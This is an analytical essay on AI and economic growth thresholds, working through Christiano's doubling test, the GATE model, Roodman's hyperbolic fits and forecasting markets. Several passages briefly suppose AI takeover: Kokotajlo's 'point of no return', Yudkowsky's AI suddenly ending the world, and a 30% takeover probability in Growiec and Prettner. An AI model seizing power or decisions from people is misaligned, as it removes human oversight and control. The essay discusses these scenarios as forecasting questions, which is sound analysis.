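AI Impacts extended Christiano's test to doublings of any length and looked for historical failures in GWP estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. A 1,000-year doubling, for example, passes only if an earlier one took at most 4,000 years.

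Output appears to have doubled twice without first doubling within a period four times as long. It doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, with no recorded earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The earlier period includes the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

The evidence for the second case is thin. Late in the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. A doubling required $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace, and longer if growth had been slower earlier. If these estimates are taken at face value, the doubling time fell from 45,000 years to 6,000 and then to 1,000. On a hyperbolic path, falls that steep would require B to be about 2.9 and then 2.6 (own arithmetic).

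A later episode nearly failed the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, mainly because output fell between 1100 and 1300. The researchers don't count this as a failure because they found an earlier doubling within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. In the Wikipedia figures, output more than doubles between 400 and 1100 (own arithmetic).

The search has weaknesses besides sparse records. It relies on one series, and a note from May 2020 marks the spreadsheet behind the results as "temporarily wrong". A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by the search's corresponding author, Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the standard estimates of early growth "kind of made-up". The two failures are therefore only weak evidence that a new way of producing things can break the pattern, and the search found no failure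 during the Industrial Revolution.

### An economy in which AI output triples every year

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post criticising Christiano's test, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, whereas hyperbolic models treat it as one system that speeds up as a whole. AI may improve steadily for years while its share of output is too small to affect the total. By the time AI visibly affects output, it may be close to transforming the whole economy. The post therefore argues that a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling is hard to picture.

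Christiano replied in a comment with a simple model. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, world output is the sum of AI output and human output. He supposed that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then happens as AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output.

To find the growth thresholds, set human output at 1 and hold it constant, and let x be AI output. A year earlier AI output was x/3, so growth over the past year, r, satisfies

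1 + x = (1 + r)(1 + x/3)

which gives x = 3r/(2 − r). Growth is 10% when AI output reaches 16% of human output, 20% when it reaches 33%, and 30% when it reaches 53%. Because AI output triples every year, it takes 0.68 years to go from the first level to the second and 0.42 years to go from the second to the third (own arithmetic). The same thresholds are 5 and 1.7 years apart on a hyperbolic path with B = 1.

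The four-year doubling ends when total output is twice what it was four years earlier, when AI output was x/81:

1 + x = 2(1 + x/81)

The solution is x = 81/79, or about 1.025. The one-year doubling starts when x = 1, so the four-year doubling ends about eight days too late and the economy fails the test. Over the four years before the one-year doubling starts, output grows by 97.6% (own arithmetic).

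Christiano expected this economy to pass the test because human output would also be growing. With human growth of 3% a year, the four-year doubling ends first, by just over two months. The gaps between thresholds lengthen to 0.88 and 0.49 years (own arithmetic).

#### How fast must AI output grow for the test to fail?

If AI output multiplies by m every year and human output is constant, the one-year doubling starts when x = 1/(m − 2). The four-year doubling ends when x = 1/(1 − 2/m⁴). The two moments coincide when

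m + 2/m⁴ = 3

The solution is m = 2.974, so the economy passes the test if AI output multiplies by less than that each year and fails if it multiplies by more. With 3% growth in human output, the threshold is about 3.2. If m is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because human output doesn't double (own arithmetic). One reply to Christiano assumed that AI's value doubles every year because that seemed to match a one-year doubling of GDP, but under his model GDP would not double in a year at that rate.

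The result of the test changes quickly around the tipping multiplier (own arithmetic):

| AI output multiplies each year by | Human growth | From 10% to 20% | From 20% to 30% | Growth over the past year when the four-year doubling ends | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.84 years | 0.53 years | 44% | Passes by 8 months |
| 3 | 0% | 0.68 years | 0.42 years | 51% | Fails by 8 days |
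| 3 | 3% | 0.88 years | 0.49 years | 45% | Passes by 2 months |
| 4 | 0% | 0.53 years | 0.32 years | 60% | Fails by 6 months |

In all four cases, growth passes 30% before the four-year doubling ends, whereas on a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55 or 1 the order is reversed. A four-year doubling therefore doesn't correspond to a single growth rate. If growth is rising, growth over the past year can be anywhere from 18.9% to 100% when the first four-year doubling ends, near the bottom of that range if growth rises slowly and near the top if output jumps (own arithmetic).

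With constant human output, the growth path is an S-curve. The continuous growth rate of the total is AI's share of output times ln 3, and it follows

dg/dt = g × (ln 3 − g)

This is the same equation as for steadily growing research effort, with a ceiling of 200% a year. Growth of 20% or 30% is far below that ceiling, so the second gap is about 0.62 of the first, close to the 0.56 for Ord's case between exponential and hyperbolic growth (own arithmetic).

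#### The eight-year version and annual data

On a hyperbolic path, the version of the test with eight-year and two-year doublings is equivalent to the four-year version, because both sides of the inequality double, which leaves the condition as B below 2. The versions differ widely in the mixed economy. When AI output triples every year and human output is constant, the first two-year doubling starts when AI output is a seventh of human output, but the eight-year doubling doesn't end until AI output equals human output. The economy fails the eight-year version by 1.8 years and the four-year version by eight days. With 3% human growth, it passes the four-year version and fails the eight-year one by 1.4 years (own arithmetic).

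The tipping multiplier is 2.974 for both versions, but it applies over different periods. To pass the four-year version, AI output must grow less than 2.974-fold in one year. To pass the eight-year version, it must grow less than 2.974-fold in two years, or 1.72-fold a year (own arithmetic). Forecasts for the two versions can therefore differ a lot and still be consistent.

Annual data make the four-year version easier to pass. The first one-year doubling can start on any day, but yearly totals show it only from one calendar year to the next, so its recorded start can be up to a year late, which gives the four-year doubling more time to finish. If the calendar year starts at a random point on the growth path, an economy where AI output triples every year and human output stays constant fails the test in yearly data only about 2% of the time. If AI output quadruples every year, the economy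 fails about half the time (own arithmetic).

### Why did Christiano raise his odds of a fast takeoff?

Christiano originally put the probability of a fast takeoff, meaning that the economy fails his test, at 30%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports about a third. In his comment on the forum post, Christiano raised it to 40–50%, but he expected almost all the failures to be close to the boundary. He put the probability of a much more abrupt jump, which he calls "teleportation", below 10% and said it had continued to fall.

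Both changes can happen together because the economy is mixed. Christiano thought the economic output of the most general AI systems was growing more than threefold a year, just above the tipping multiplier. At that rate, small changes in the assumptions determine whether the economy passes the test. An economy that fails by a week is almost the same as one that passes by two months, so we can infer little from a higher probability of failing about how abrupt he expects the change to be.

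He also listed several reasons why takeoff might be slower than the simple model implies. The most important is complementarity, meaning that people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. One source of complementarity is horizon length, the length of the tasks that AI systems can handle. While AI is limited to short tasks, people still have to do the longer ones. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

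His comment doesn't calculate the effect of complementarity, but a standard production function can. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work is 2, so that output is (√A + √H)², where A and H are what AI and people could each produce alone. If A triples every year and H is constant, the four-year doubling ends 1.8 years before the one-year doubling starts, whereas without complementarity it ends eight days after. The yearly growth multiple of A above which the four-year doubling no longer ends first rises from about 3 to 5.6 (own arithmetic).

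When AI and human work are complements, growth accelerates over more years because even a small amount of AI work raises the value of human work. Growth takes 1.35 years to rise from 10% to 20% and another 0.83 years to reach 30%, about twice as long as with perfect substitutes. The four-year doubling ends when growth over the past year is 35%, which is closer to the 30% threshold (own arithmetic).

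One reply to Christiano's comment called complementarity the main point of disagreement and argued that it is low enough to ignore. Under that assumption, the result depends almost entirely on how fast AI output grows. Christiano conceded that full automation might have big advantages that reduce complementarity, but he thought some complementarity would clearly remain.

He gave two other reasons for a slower takeoff. Capital, including the computers that AI research needs, grows more slowly than AI labour. Part of AI's current growth comes from rapid increases in investment, which become harder to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

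Two effects could, however, raise the yearly multiplier as AI's share of the economy grows. Most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do, so AI could speed up its own progress when its total output equals that of millions of people instead of billions. The value of each additional AI system could also rise as the systems improve, in which case AI's economic output would accelerate before the transformation. A multiplier of 2.5 could then pass 3 before the test is decided.

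The result may also depend on how statisticians value AI research. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors inside a few companies, the measured value of that research depends on the price those companies put on it. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by other plausible ones. He considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely if output reflected the long-run value of the research.

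Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI systems would earn before AI transforms the economy. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the outcome would depend strongly on how investors valued AI companies.

### What if output never records the change?

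All these calculations assume that AI has time to raise output before it changes the world in other ways. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that it may not have that time. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this point could easily come years before world growth accelerates.

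The four-year doubling could arrive after the change that forecasters most want to anticipate. Speeding up the whole economy could take several years, since it may involve designing new products, building factories and displacing established firms. Gaining political or military power could take less time. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day might influence a government but would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Governments might also keep their best AI systems secret instead of selling access to them.

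Kokotajlo also points out that European empires had conquered much of the world by 1700, before world output began to grow noticeably faster. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his historical example but still thought a gap between faster growth and the point of no return was plausible. He does not claim that the point of no return always comes before growth accelerates.

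Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger objection when he discussed the test with Christiano in a published chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly ended the world. He thought regulation and slow adoption would prevent weaker systems from doubling the economy within four years. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as a one-year doubling, in which case the economy would fail the test without first reaching 10%, 20% or 30% growth.

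Christiano replied that AI should become more useful in small steps and overtake people when the two are improving at about the same speed. After that, he expected AI's impact to take roughly a year to double, not weeks. Growth in total output would speed up noticeably at the crossover because the faster-growing part of output would be as large as the rest. Yudkowsky doubted that smooth technological progress implies smooth economic effects, since a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the impact.

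Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a bet that could settle the question sooner, and considered one on whether world output would grow 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI would look much more like Christiano's prediction than his own. They did not agree on terms, partly because Yudkowsky could not win the bet before the world ended.

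The warning a 10% threshold would give depends on the growth path. On a hyperbolic path with B = 1, growth over the past year reaches 10% eight years before the first one-year doubling starts. If AI output triples every year and human output is constant, growth reaches 10% only 1.7 years before that doubling starts (own arithmetic).

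## How far apart are the thresholds in published AI growth models and forecasts?

In two models calibrated to AI progress, growth reaches 20% no more than two years after it reaches 10%, compared with nine years on a hyperbolic path that accelerates as strongly as growth has historically. Surveys and forecasting platforms rarely give dates for the thresholds and mostly cover whether growth will reach them at all. Forecasts on one Metaculus question imply about a 57% chance that growth reaches 10% this century and just under a 25% chance that it reaches 30% (own arithmetic).

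### The GATE model

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how investment in AI feeds back into the world economy. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI describe it in *GATE* (2025). A single planner divides world output between consumption, AI and ordinary capital such as buildings to maximise people's consumption over time. Spending on AI pays for chips, data centres and research, which raise "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI take over more kinds of work and supplies more digital workers for each kind. Output rises, and the planner reinvests part of the increase.

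Several assumptions slow this loop. Building up capital quickly costs extra, and tasks are complements, so slow human work limits the gains from faster machines (a Baumol effect). The parameter controlling this effect defaults to −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61 (own arithmetic). The model also leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports a default simulation that starts in 2025 and in which the world economy grows 23% in 2027. If growth began at an ordinary rate, it must have passed both 10% and 20% within about two years. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to prove correct.

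To tame the model, they added three optional restrictions. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Potlogea and Ho link growth to the share of tasks that AI can do, which gives a rough order for the thresholds:

| Growth a year | Share of tasks automated, default | Share of tasks automated, all three restrictions |
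|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 30% | just under 40% |
| 20% | about 30% | between 40% and 100% |
| 30% | 50–70% | around 100% |

The 10% row and the position of 20% in the last column are inferred from their figures, which include 12% growth at 40% automation with the restrictions on.

Turning these shares into years requires assuming a pace of automation. If automation increases by ten percentage points a year, growth would take two to four years to rise from 20% to 30% in the default case, and about six years to rise from 10% to 30% with the restrictions on (own arithmetic). In the model, however, faster automation itself raises growth, so a slower pace would also change the shares in the table.

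Much of the speed comes from how much the planner invests. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP, which is 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres (own arithmetic). The first two restrictions together still leave it at about 15% of GWP. Since nobody invests on that scale, GATE's dates are too early, and its gaps are probably too short. Epoch AI treats the model's outputs as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. The more useful result is that 30% growth needs substantially more automation than 20% does.

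### A singularity within six years

GATE leaves little room for rapid progress in software alone. According to Potlogea and Ho, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew more than 1,000% a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead treats software as one of several sectors that do research. Ideas from one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Automation strengthens both feedback loops, and growth becomes super-exponential if together they outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

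A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

The dates of 10%, 20% and 30% growth cannot be recovered from a singularity date alone, because an economy can accelerate early or late on the way there. The possible gaps are easier to limit if we assume that the whole economy follows the earlier equation dg/dt = g × (p + q × g), with p for inputs that grow on their own and q for feedback. Starting from a continuous rate g0, the singularity arrives after T years, where

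T = (1/p) × ln(1 + p/(q × g0))

When p is zero, this becomes T = 1/(q × g0). Setting T to six years and starting from 3% annual growth leaves many combinations of p and q. Three of them give the following dates, in years after the start (own arithmetic):

| p | q | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

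The date of 10% growth varies by three years, but the gaps between thresholds are all short. If p is zero or more, the gap from 10% to 20% can't exceed about 14 months, and the gap from 20% to 30% can't exceed about six months. If the singularity came after three years instead of six, these limits would halve (own arithmetic).

The first row requires feedback ten times as strong as Roodman's estimate from historical data. Using a single equation is also a simplification, since in a model with several sectors software could accelerate well ahead of the rest of the economy. The table therefore shows what a six-year singularity would mean for a uniform economy, not the path that Davidson and colleagues simulated.

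### Gaps that come from assumptions

In some published growth paths, the gap between thresholds exists only because of the yearly figures chosen for the path. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced AI is riskier when it is developed in an economy that pursues growth. To show how widely expectations differ, the paper draws five paths for world output per person, each based on another author's work.

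Their "intelligence explosion" path follows Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Output per person grows 2.07% a year until the end of 2026, 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028. The path therefore passes 10% in 2027 and reaches both 20% and 30% in 2028.

This one-year gap is an assumption. O'Neill and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner for growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, but they chose 15% growth for 2027 themselves. If they had chosen 25%, growth would have passed 10% and 20% in the same year, and if they had chosen 5%, it would have passed all three thresholds in 2028. In their path, one year's growth does not affect the next year's, as it would with a feedback loop.

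O'Neill and colleagues base their "baseline AGI" path on a scenario from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model in which full automation takes 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year. They assume that growth rises in a straight line from 2.07% to 18% in 2045 and then stays there. Growth passes 10% in about 2035 and 15% in 2042, but never reaches 20% (own arithmetic).

At 18% annual growth, output per person doubles every 4.2 years, so it never doubles within four years. Total output would double in 3.97 years if population still grew 0.91% a year (own arithmetic).

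In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) put the limit on growth within the range of the thresholds. As long as some essential work needs people, human labour limits output, however many machines there are. If machines can do all of it, output grows in proportion to computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner then expect growth to rise towards the rate at which these accumulate, which they put at 20–30% a year based on the historical rate of Moore's Law.

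Growth could then level off below 30%, and even if its limit were exactly 30%, the economy would approach a "more than 30%" threshold without meeting it. The limit depends heavily on which computers are included. Growiec and Prettner deliberately use general-purpose computing and robots instead of the faster-growing compute for training AI. If output grew as fast as the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips, which has doubled about every ten months, the limit would be 130% a year (own arithmetic).

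### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys of expected growth are little help with thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about the next 5 and 25 years. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median US growth forecast of 2.5%, compared with the usual baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

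That median is below every AI milestone, so the median respondent has no date for reaching any of them. It also doesn't show the less likely outcomes with much higher growth. Economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, which they thought could raise growth substantially, according to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario. These are probabilities of AI progress scenarios, not of 10% or 30% growth.

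Metaculus users have come closer to answering the question. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* asks for the highest growth in any single year of this century, and Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* covers the near term. Two older questions measure time from a breakthrough in AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* uses a threshold of 25% growth, and Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* uses 30%.

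On Manifold, people bet play money. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* has two siblings with the same wording and different deadlines. Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* asks instead about a tenfold rise by 2035. The figures below are from saved copies of the pages, with the month of each copy:

| Platform | What people forecast | Forecast | People | Copy |
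|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Highest world growth in any year this century | median 11.3% | 52 | August 2026 |
| Metaculus | World growth in 2030 | median 4.39% | 36 | June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Years from AGI to 25% growth | median 3.96 | 63 | March 2025 |
| Barnett, on Metaculus | 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% | 165 | October 2024 |
| Manifold | Over 30% growth in one year before 2027 | 3% | 19 | July 2025 |
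| Manifold | Over 30% growth in one year before 2035 | 25% | 44 | May 2025 |
| Manifold | Over 30% growth in one year before 2043 | 45% | 30 | July 2025 |
| Manifold | Tenfold rise in world GDP by 2035 | 10% | 16 | May 2025 |

None of these surveys or questions had the same people estimate when growth would reach each of two thresholds. The question about peak growth comes closest, because a single distribution covers every threshold.

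#### One distribution, several thresholds

Metaculus gives a median of 11.3% and a range of 7.21% to 28.9%, which by its usual convention is the middle half of the forecast. Interpolating between these points on a logarithmic scale gives about a 57% chance that world growth exceeds 10% in some year this century. The chance falls to 42% for a threshold of 15%, 35% for 20%, and just under 25% for 30% (own arithmetic).

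These 52 forecasters probably don't expect any of this soon. The 2030 question, which a different and smaller group answered, has a range of 2.86% to 6.01%. Even the upper end is well below 10%, and far below the 30% growth from 2028 in O'Neill and colleagues' path.

#### Two thresholds after human-level AI

The two questions about growth after a breakthrough seem comparable. For 25% growth, the upper end of the range is 14.8 years after AGI, which suggests about a 75% chance of reaching that rate within 15 years. The chance of reaching 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI is 57%, about 18 points lower for a threshold five points higher.

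The time needed to accelerate can't explain a fall that large. On a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, growth takes 1.2 years to rise from 25% to 30%. The forecast for 25% growth gains about 2.3 points of probability a year between its median and its upper end, so a 1.2-year delay would lower the probability by about three points (own arithmetic). The rest could reflect scenarios where growth peaks between 25% and 30%, but the comparison is weak. Different forecasters answered the questions at different times, and the questions define the starting breakthrough differently. A question that asks for a number of years may also attract answers from people who assume the growth will happen.

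#### One platform, two wordings

The two Manifold markets are easier to compare, since both copies are from May 2025 and both deadlines are in 2035. Traders put the probability of a single year of more than 30% growth at 25%, and of a tenfold rise at 10%. Tenfold growth in ten years averages 25.9% a year, which is below 30%, but it is less likely because the growth has to continue for a decade.

Suppose growth starts at 3% and the continuous rate rises linearly. For the economy to grow tenfold in ten years, growth must reach 54% a year by the end, passing 30% after 5.8 years. The tenfold market is therefore roughly a bet on 30% growth by early 2031. Interpolating between Manifold's markets for 2027 and 2035 gives a 14% chance of 30% growth by then, close to the 10% that traders gave the tenfold rise (own arithmetic). The two wordings may differ by 15 points mainly because the tenfold one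 requires the acceleration to start four years earlier.

The choice of platform can matter more than the threshold. A list of Manifold questions copied in September 2025 shows a 58% chance that world growth exceeds 21% at some point this century, while the Metaculus distribution implies a chance of about a third (own arithmetic). That difference is larger than the drop in probability on Metaculus when the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. Manifold's traders may be more optimistic about AI, and both platforms have so few participants that a handful could move the result.

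### The Besiroglu–Clancy debate

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the GATE model, discussed a future in which AI can do most or all of the tasks people do. Both counted growth as explosive if it was at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade, but they gave very different probabilities for it. Clancy takes the past century's average to be 2% a year per person, so the threshold is 20%.

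Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Clancy gave 10% to 20%, "with most of that probability clustered around the low end of explosive growth". Besiroglu also thought AI matching human abilities was about 80% likely to arrive this century. Multiplying his two figures gives about 52% (own arithmetic).

Clancy's main objection is that tasks machines can't yet do would be bottlenecks. In a model he describes, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, inventing new technology requires many tasks, and none can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced researchers retrain for the other half, progress doubles. But if automation takes over 1% of tasks a year while each remaining task needs 1% more hours, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened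 in the 20th century, when electricity and computers transformed daily life without a visible change in US growth. Growth could become explosive only if automation sped up greatly or reached every task.

Besiroglu accepted that explosive growth probably needs accelerating or complete automation, but he expected AI to provide it. AI that can do anything a person can do might take over many tasks at once, unlike past machines, which automated small parts of production and required costly changes elsewhere. Computing power can also grow much faster than a workforce. He estimated that even if people still had to do 25% of tasks, AI could raise output roughly 10- to 100-fold.

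The time that such a rise takes determines which thresholds it meets. These are the average growth rates it would produce (own arithmetic):

| Rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 25.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Hundredfold | 58.5% | 25.9% | 16.6% | 4.7% |

Even a tenfold rise over 20 years averages only about 12% a year, which is above a 10% threshold but below a 20% one. Besiroglu recognised this dependence on timing. He said that someone defending the sceptical view would have to show that automation will take about a century.

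Clancy's probability is especially sensitive to the threshold because he put most of it at the low end. If "most" means at least half, and the low end is growth between 20% and 30%, he gives at most a 5% to 10% chance of growth above 30% for a decade (own arithmetic). Besiroglu did not say how his 65% was distributed, so the two could disagree more about a 30% threshold than about the one they discussed.

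### Why does a higher threshold lower the probability so much?

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% delays the date by three years on the hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, but rules out any path that levels off first. Clancy's task model shows how easily growth could stop between thresholds. If machines do their share instantly and displaced researchers retrain, automating a share s of tasks makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Starting from 2% growth and ignoring the rising difficulty of ideas, the thresholds require the following shares (own arithmetic):

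| Growth a year | Share of research tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 30% | 93.3% |

If automation advances by one percentage point a year, growth takes 10 years to rise from 10% to 20% and 3.3 years to rise from 20% to 30%, the same ratio as on a hyperbolic path. But if people must always do 8% of the tasks, growth levels off at 25%. A forecaster who can't tell whether the lasting human share will be 5% or 9% doesn't know whether growth will reach 30%, but can be confident that it will reach 20%. In GATE's default run, 20% growth requires automating only about 30% of tasks, partly because scaling up AI work can compensate for some of the missing human work. Clancy's example doesn't allow this substitution, so the same ceiling on automation has very different effects in the two models.

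Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would hold back an economy in which AI does everything else, so growth would increase tenfold or more only if AI also took over the key decisions. In one of their illustrative cases, transformative AI is certain to arrive and the probability of a takeover is 30%, so faster growth is certain but a tenfold increase has a probability of at most 30%. Forecasting whether growth will cross a high threshold, unlike a modest one, therefore requires predicting who will make the key decisions as well as what AI will be able to do.

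A question's deadline affects how much of the gap in probability between two growth thresholds comes from delay in reaching the higher one. On Manifold, the chance of 30% growth rises from 25% by 2035 to 45% by 2043, or 2.5 points a year, so a three-year delay lowers the chance by about 7.5 points on a question with a deadline in that period (own arithmetic). With a deadline in 2100, the same delay matters only if growth would otherwise pass the threshold in the last three years of the century. Yet the chance implied by the Metaculus distribution falls by 22 points between the 10% and 20% thresholds, and by about another 10 between 20% and 30%. Most of that fall must come from cases where growth peaks below the higher threshold.

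A forecast can therefore have a median date for one growth threshold but not for a higher one. The Metaculus distribution implies a more than even chance of 10% growth this century, so the median date for that threshold falls before 2100. The chance of 20% growth is only about one in three, so that threshold has no median date this century.

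## Does the date depend more on the threshold or on the assumed growth path?

The date depends far more on the assumed growth path than on the threshold, as long as growth eventually passes both thresholds. On a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, growth reaches 30% three years after it reaches 20%. Starting that path in 2020 at 3.5% growth instead of 7% delays both dates by 26 years, and starting at 2% instead of 7% delays them by 65 (own arithmetic). The 7% figure comes from the most careful fit to the history of world output, while 3.5% is roughly the world economy's growth rate in recent decades.

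### Roodman's random histories

Roodman added chance to the hyperbolic law. In his model, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = a × Y^B + δ + ε

where a × Y^B is the law itself, δ is a small constant loss and ε is a random shock. Because a shock affects all later growth, an epidemic could, in Roodman's example, delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

Roodman chose the parameter values that make the GWP series from 10,000 BCE to 2019 most probable, then ran the fitted model forward many times. Of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE and others haven't done so by 5000 CE. The median singularity is in 1527. Starting from actual 2019 output, he gets a median of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

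That range reflects imprecise estimates of the parameters, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman's choice of data alone moves the median across much of the range. If he adds three observations from before 10,000 BCE, the median is 2041 with figures for every tenth year after 1950 and 2060 with annual figures. That 19-year difference is larger than the 12 years between reaching 10% growth and reaching 30%.

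The model has also overpredicted recent growth. Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and compared the next observation with the simulated range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history implied. The four observations since 1990 were low, which postponed the projected singularity. The model gives a median date of 2031 when fitted only to data up to 2000, and adding 19 more years of data makes that date 16 years later.

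In an older extrapolation, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so the extrapolation is about to fail.

### What if the path starts from today's growth rate?

Davidson traced much of the problem to the starting rate. The model calculates growth from the level of output, without directly using recent growth rates. Output is now far above its 20th-century average, so the model's median growth for 2020 is 7%. Actual growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years, and the richest economies were growing at about 2%. Starting from a median of 7%, the model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043.

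Davidson then forced the model to start from a lower growth rate. One method multiplied its growth rate by 2/7 at every step, which cut growth in 2020 from 7% to 2% and moved the median date of 30% growth to 2110. A second method gave dates between 2120 and 2140. When he set growth in 2020 to 3.5%, the date was about 2075.

The gap formula ignores chance but gives similar dates. Apart from Davidson's simulations, the figures in this table are own arithmetic, with B = 0.55:

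| Growth in 2020 | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth | 30% growth in Davidson's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2028 | 2037 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2054 | 2063 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2093 | 2102 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

The starting rate matters so much because the wait depends on 1/g at the start minus 1/g at the threshold. 1/g is 29.1 for 3.5% growth, but only 5.5 for 20% and 3.8 for 30%, so switching between the 20% and 30% thresholds changes the difference very little (own arithmetic).

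Davidson makes the same point by counting doublings of the growth rate. The rate must double 1.8 times to rise from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. A model that starts at 7% therefore skips the first half of the doublings, which are slower. With B = 0.55, they take 65 of the 83 years between 2% and 24% (own arithmetic).

Even a small error in the starting rate changes the date more than the choice between a 20% and a 30% threshold does. Lowering the starting rate from 3.5% to 3% delays every threshold by 8.7 years. The IMF's two figures for world growth in 2025, 3.4% at purchasing power parity and 2.9% at market exchange rates, give dates nine years apart. The date also depends on B. If growth starts at 3.5% in 2020, it reaches 30% in 2079 if B is 0.43, in 2060 if B is 0.63 and in 2045 if B is 1 (own arithmetic).

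One commenter on Davidson's analysis raised the possibility that true growth is closer to 7% than the statistics show, because price indices handle new products badly. No price index for 2000 could include an iPhone, for example. Davidson doubted that the correction would be large enough. Growth figures for the 1700s and 1800s have the same flaw, and estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email are too small to change GDP growth much.

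For forecasts of the next few decades, he gives his adjusted versions more weight than the original. He doesn't claim that they are better models, and they would overcorrect if recent decades have been unusually slow.

### When would AI restart the acceleration?

Davidson's more basic objection is that Roodman's model assumes output still feeds back into population, so it can't predict when AI will restart that feedback.

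He therefore rejects the argument that transformative AI must be close because history suggests 30% growth soon and only AI could cause it. Anyone who had argued this way in recent decades would have been wrong, because the predicted date kept moving later. He trusts semi-endogenous models by default, which can explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth since. They imply that growth will gradually slow if world population stabilises.

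If AI does restore the feedback, the date when this happens shifts every threshold by the same number of years, so the gaps between them stay the same. The starting rate still matters. Growth reaches 30% about 55 years after the restart if it builds up from 3%, but after 20 years if it first jumps to 7%, the rate the fitted law gives for an economy of 2020's size (own arithmetic). Davidson offers some support for the faster case. He thinks the original model may be a better guide to how fast the economy could grow if the population were as large as output could support, and AI systems can be copied much faster than people can have children.

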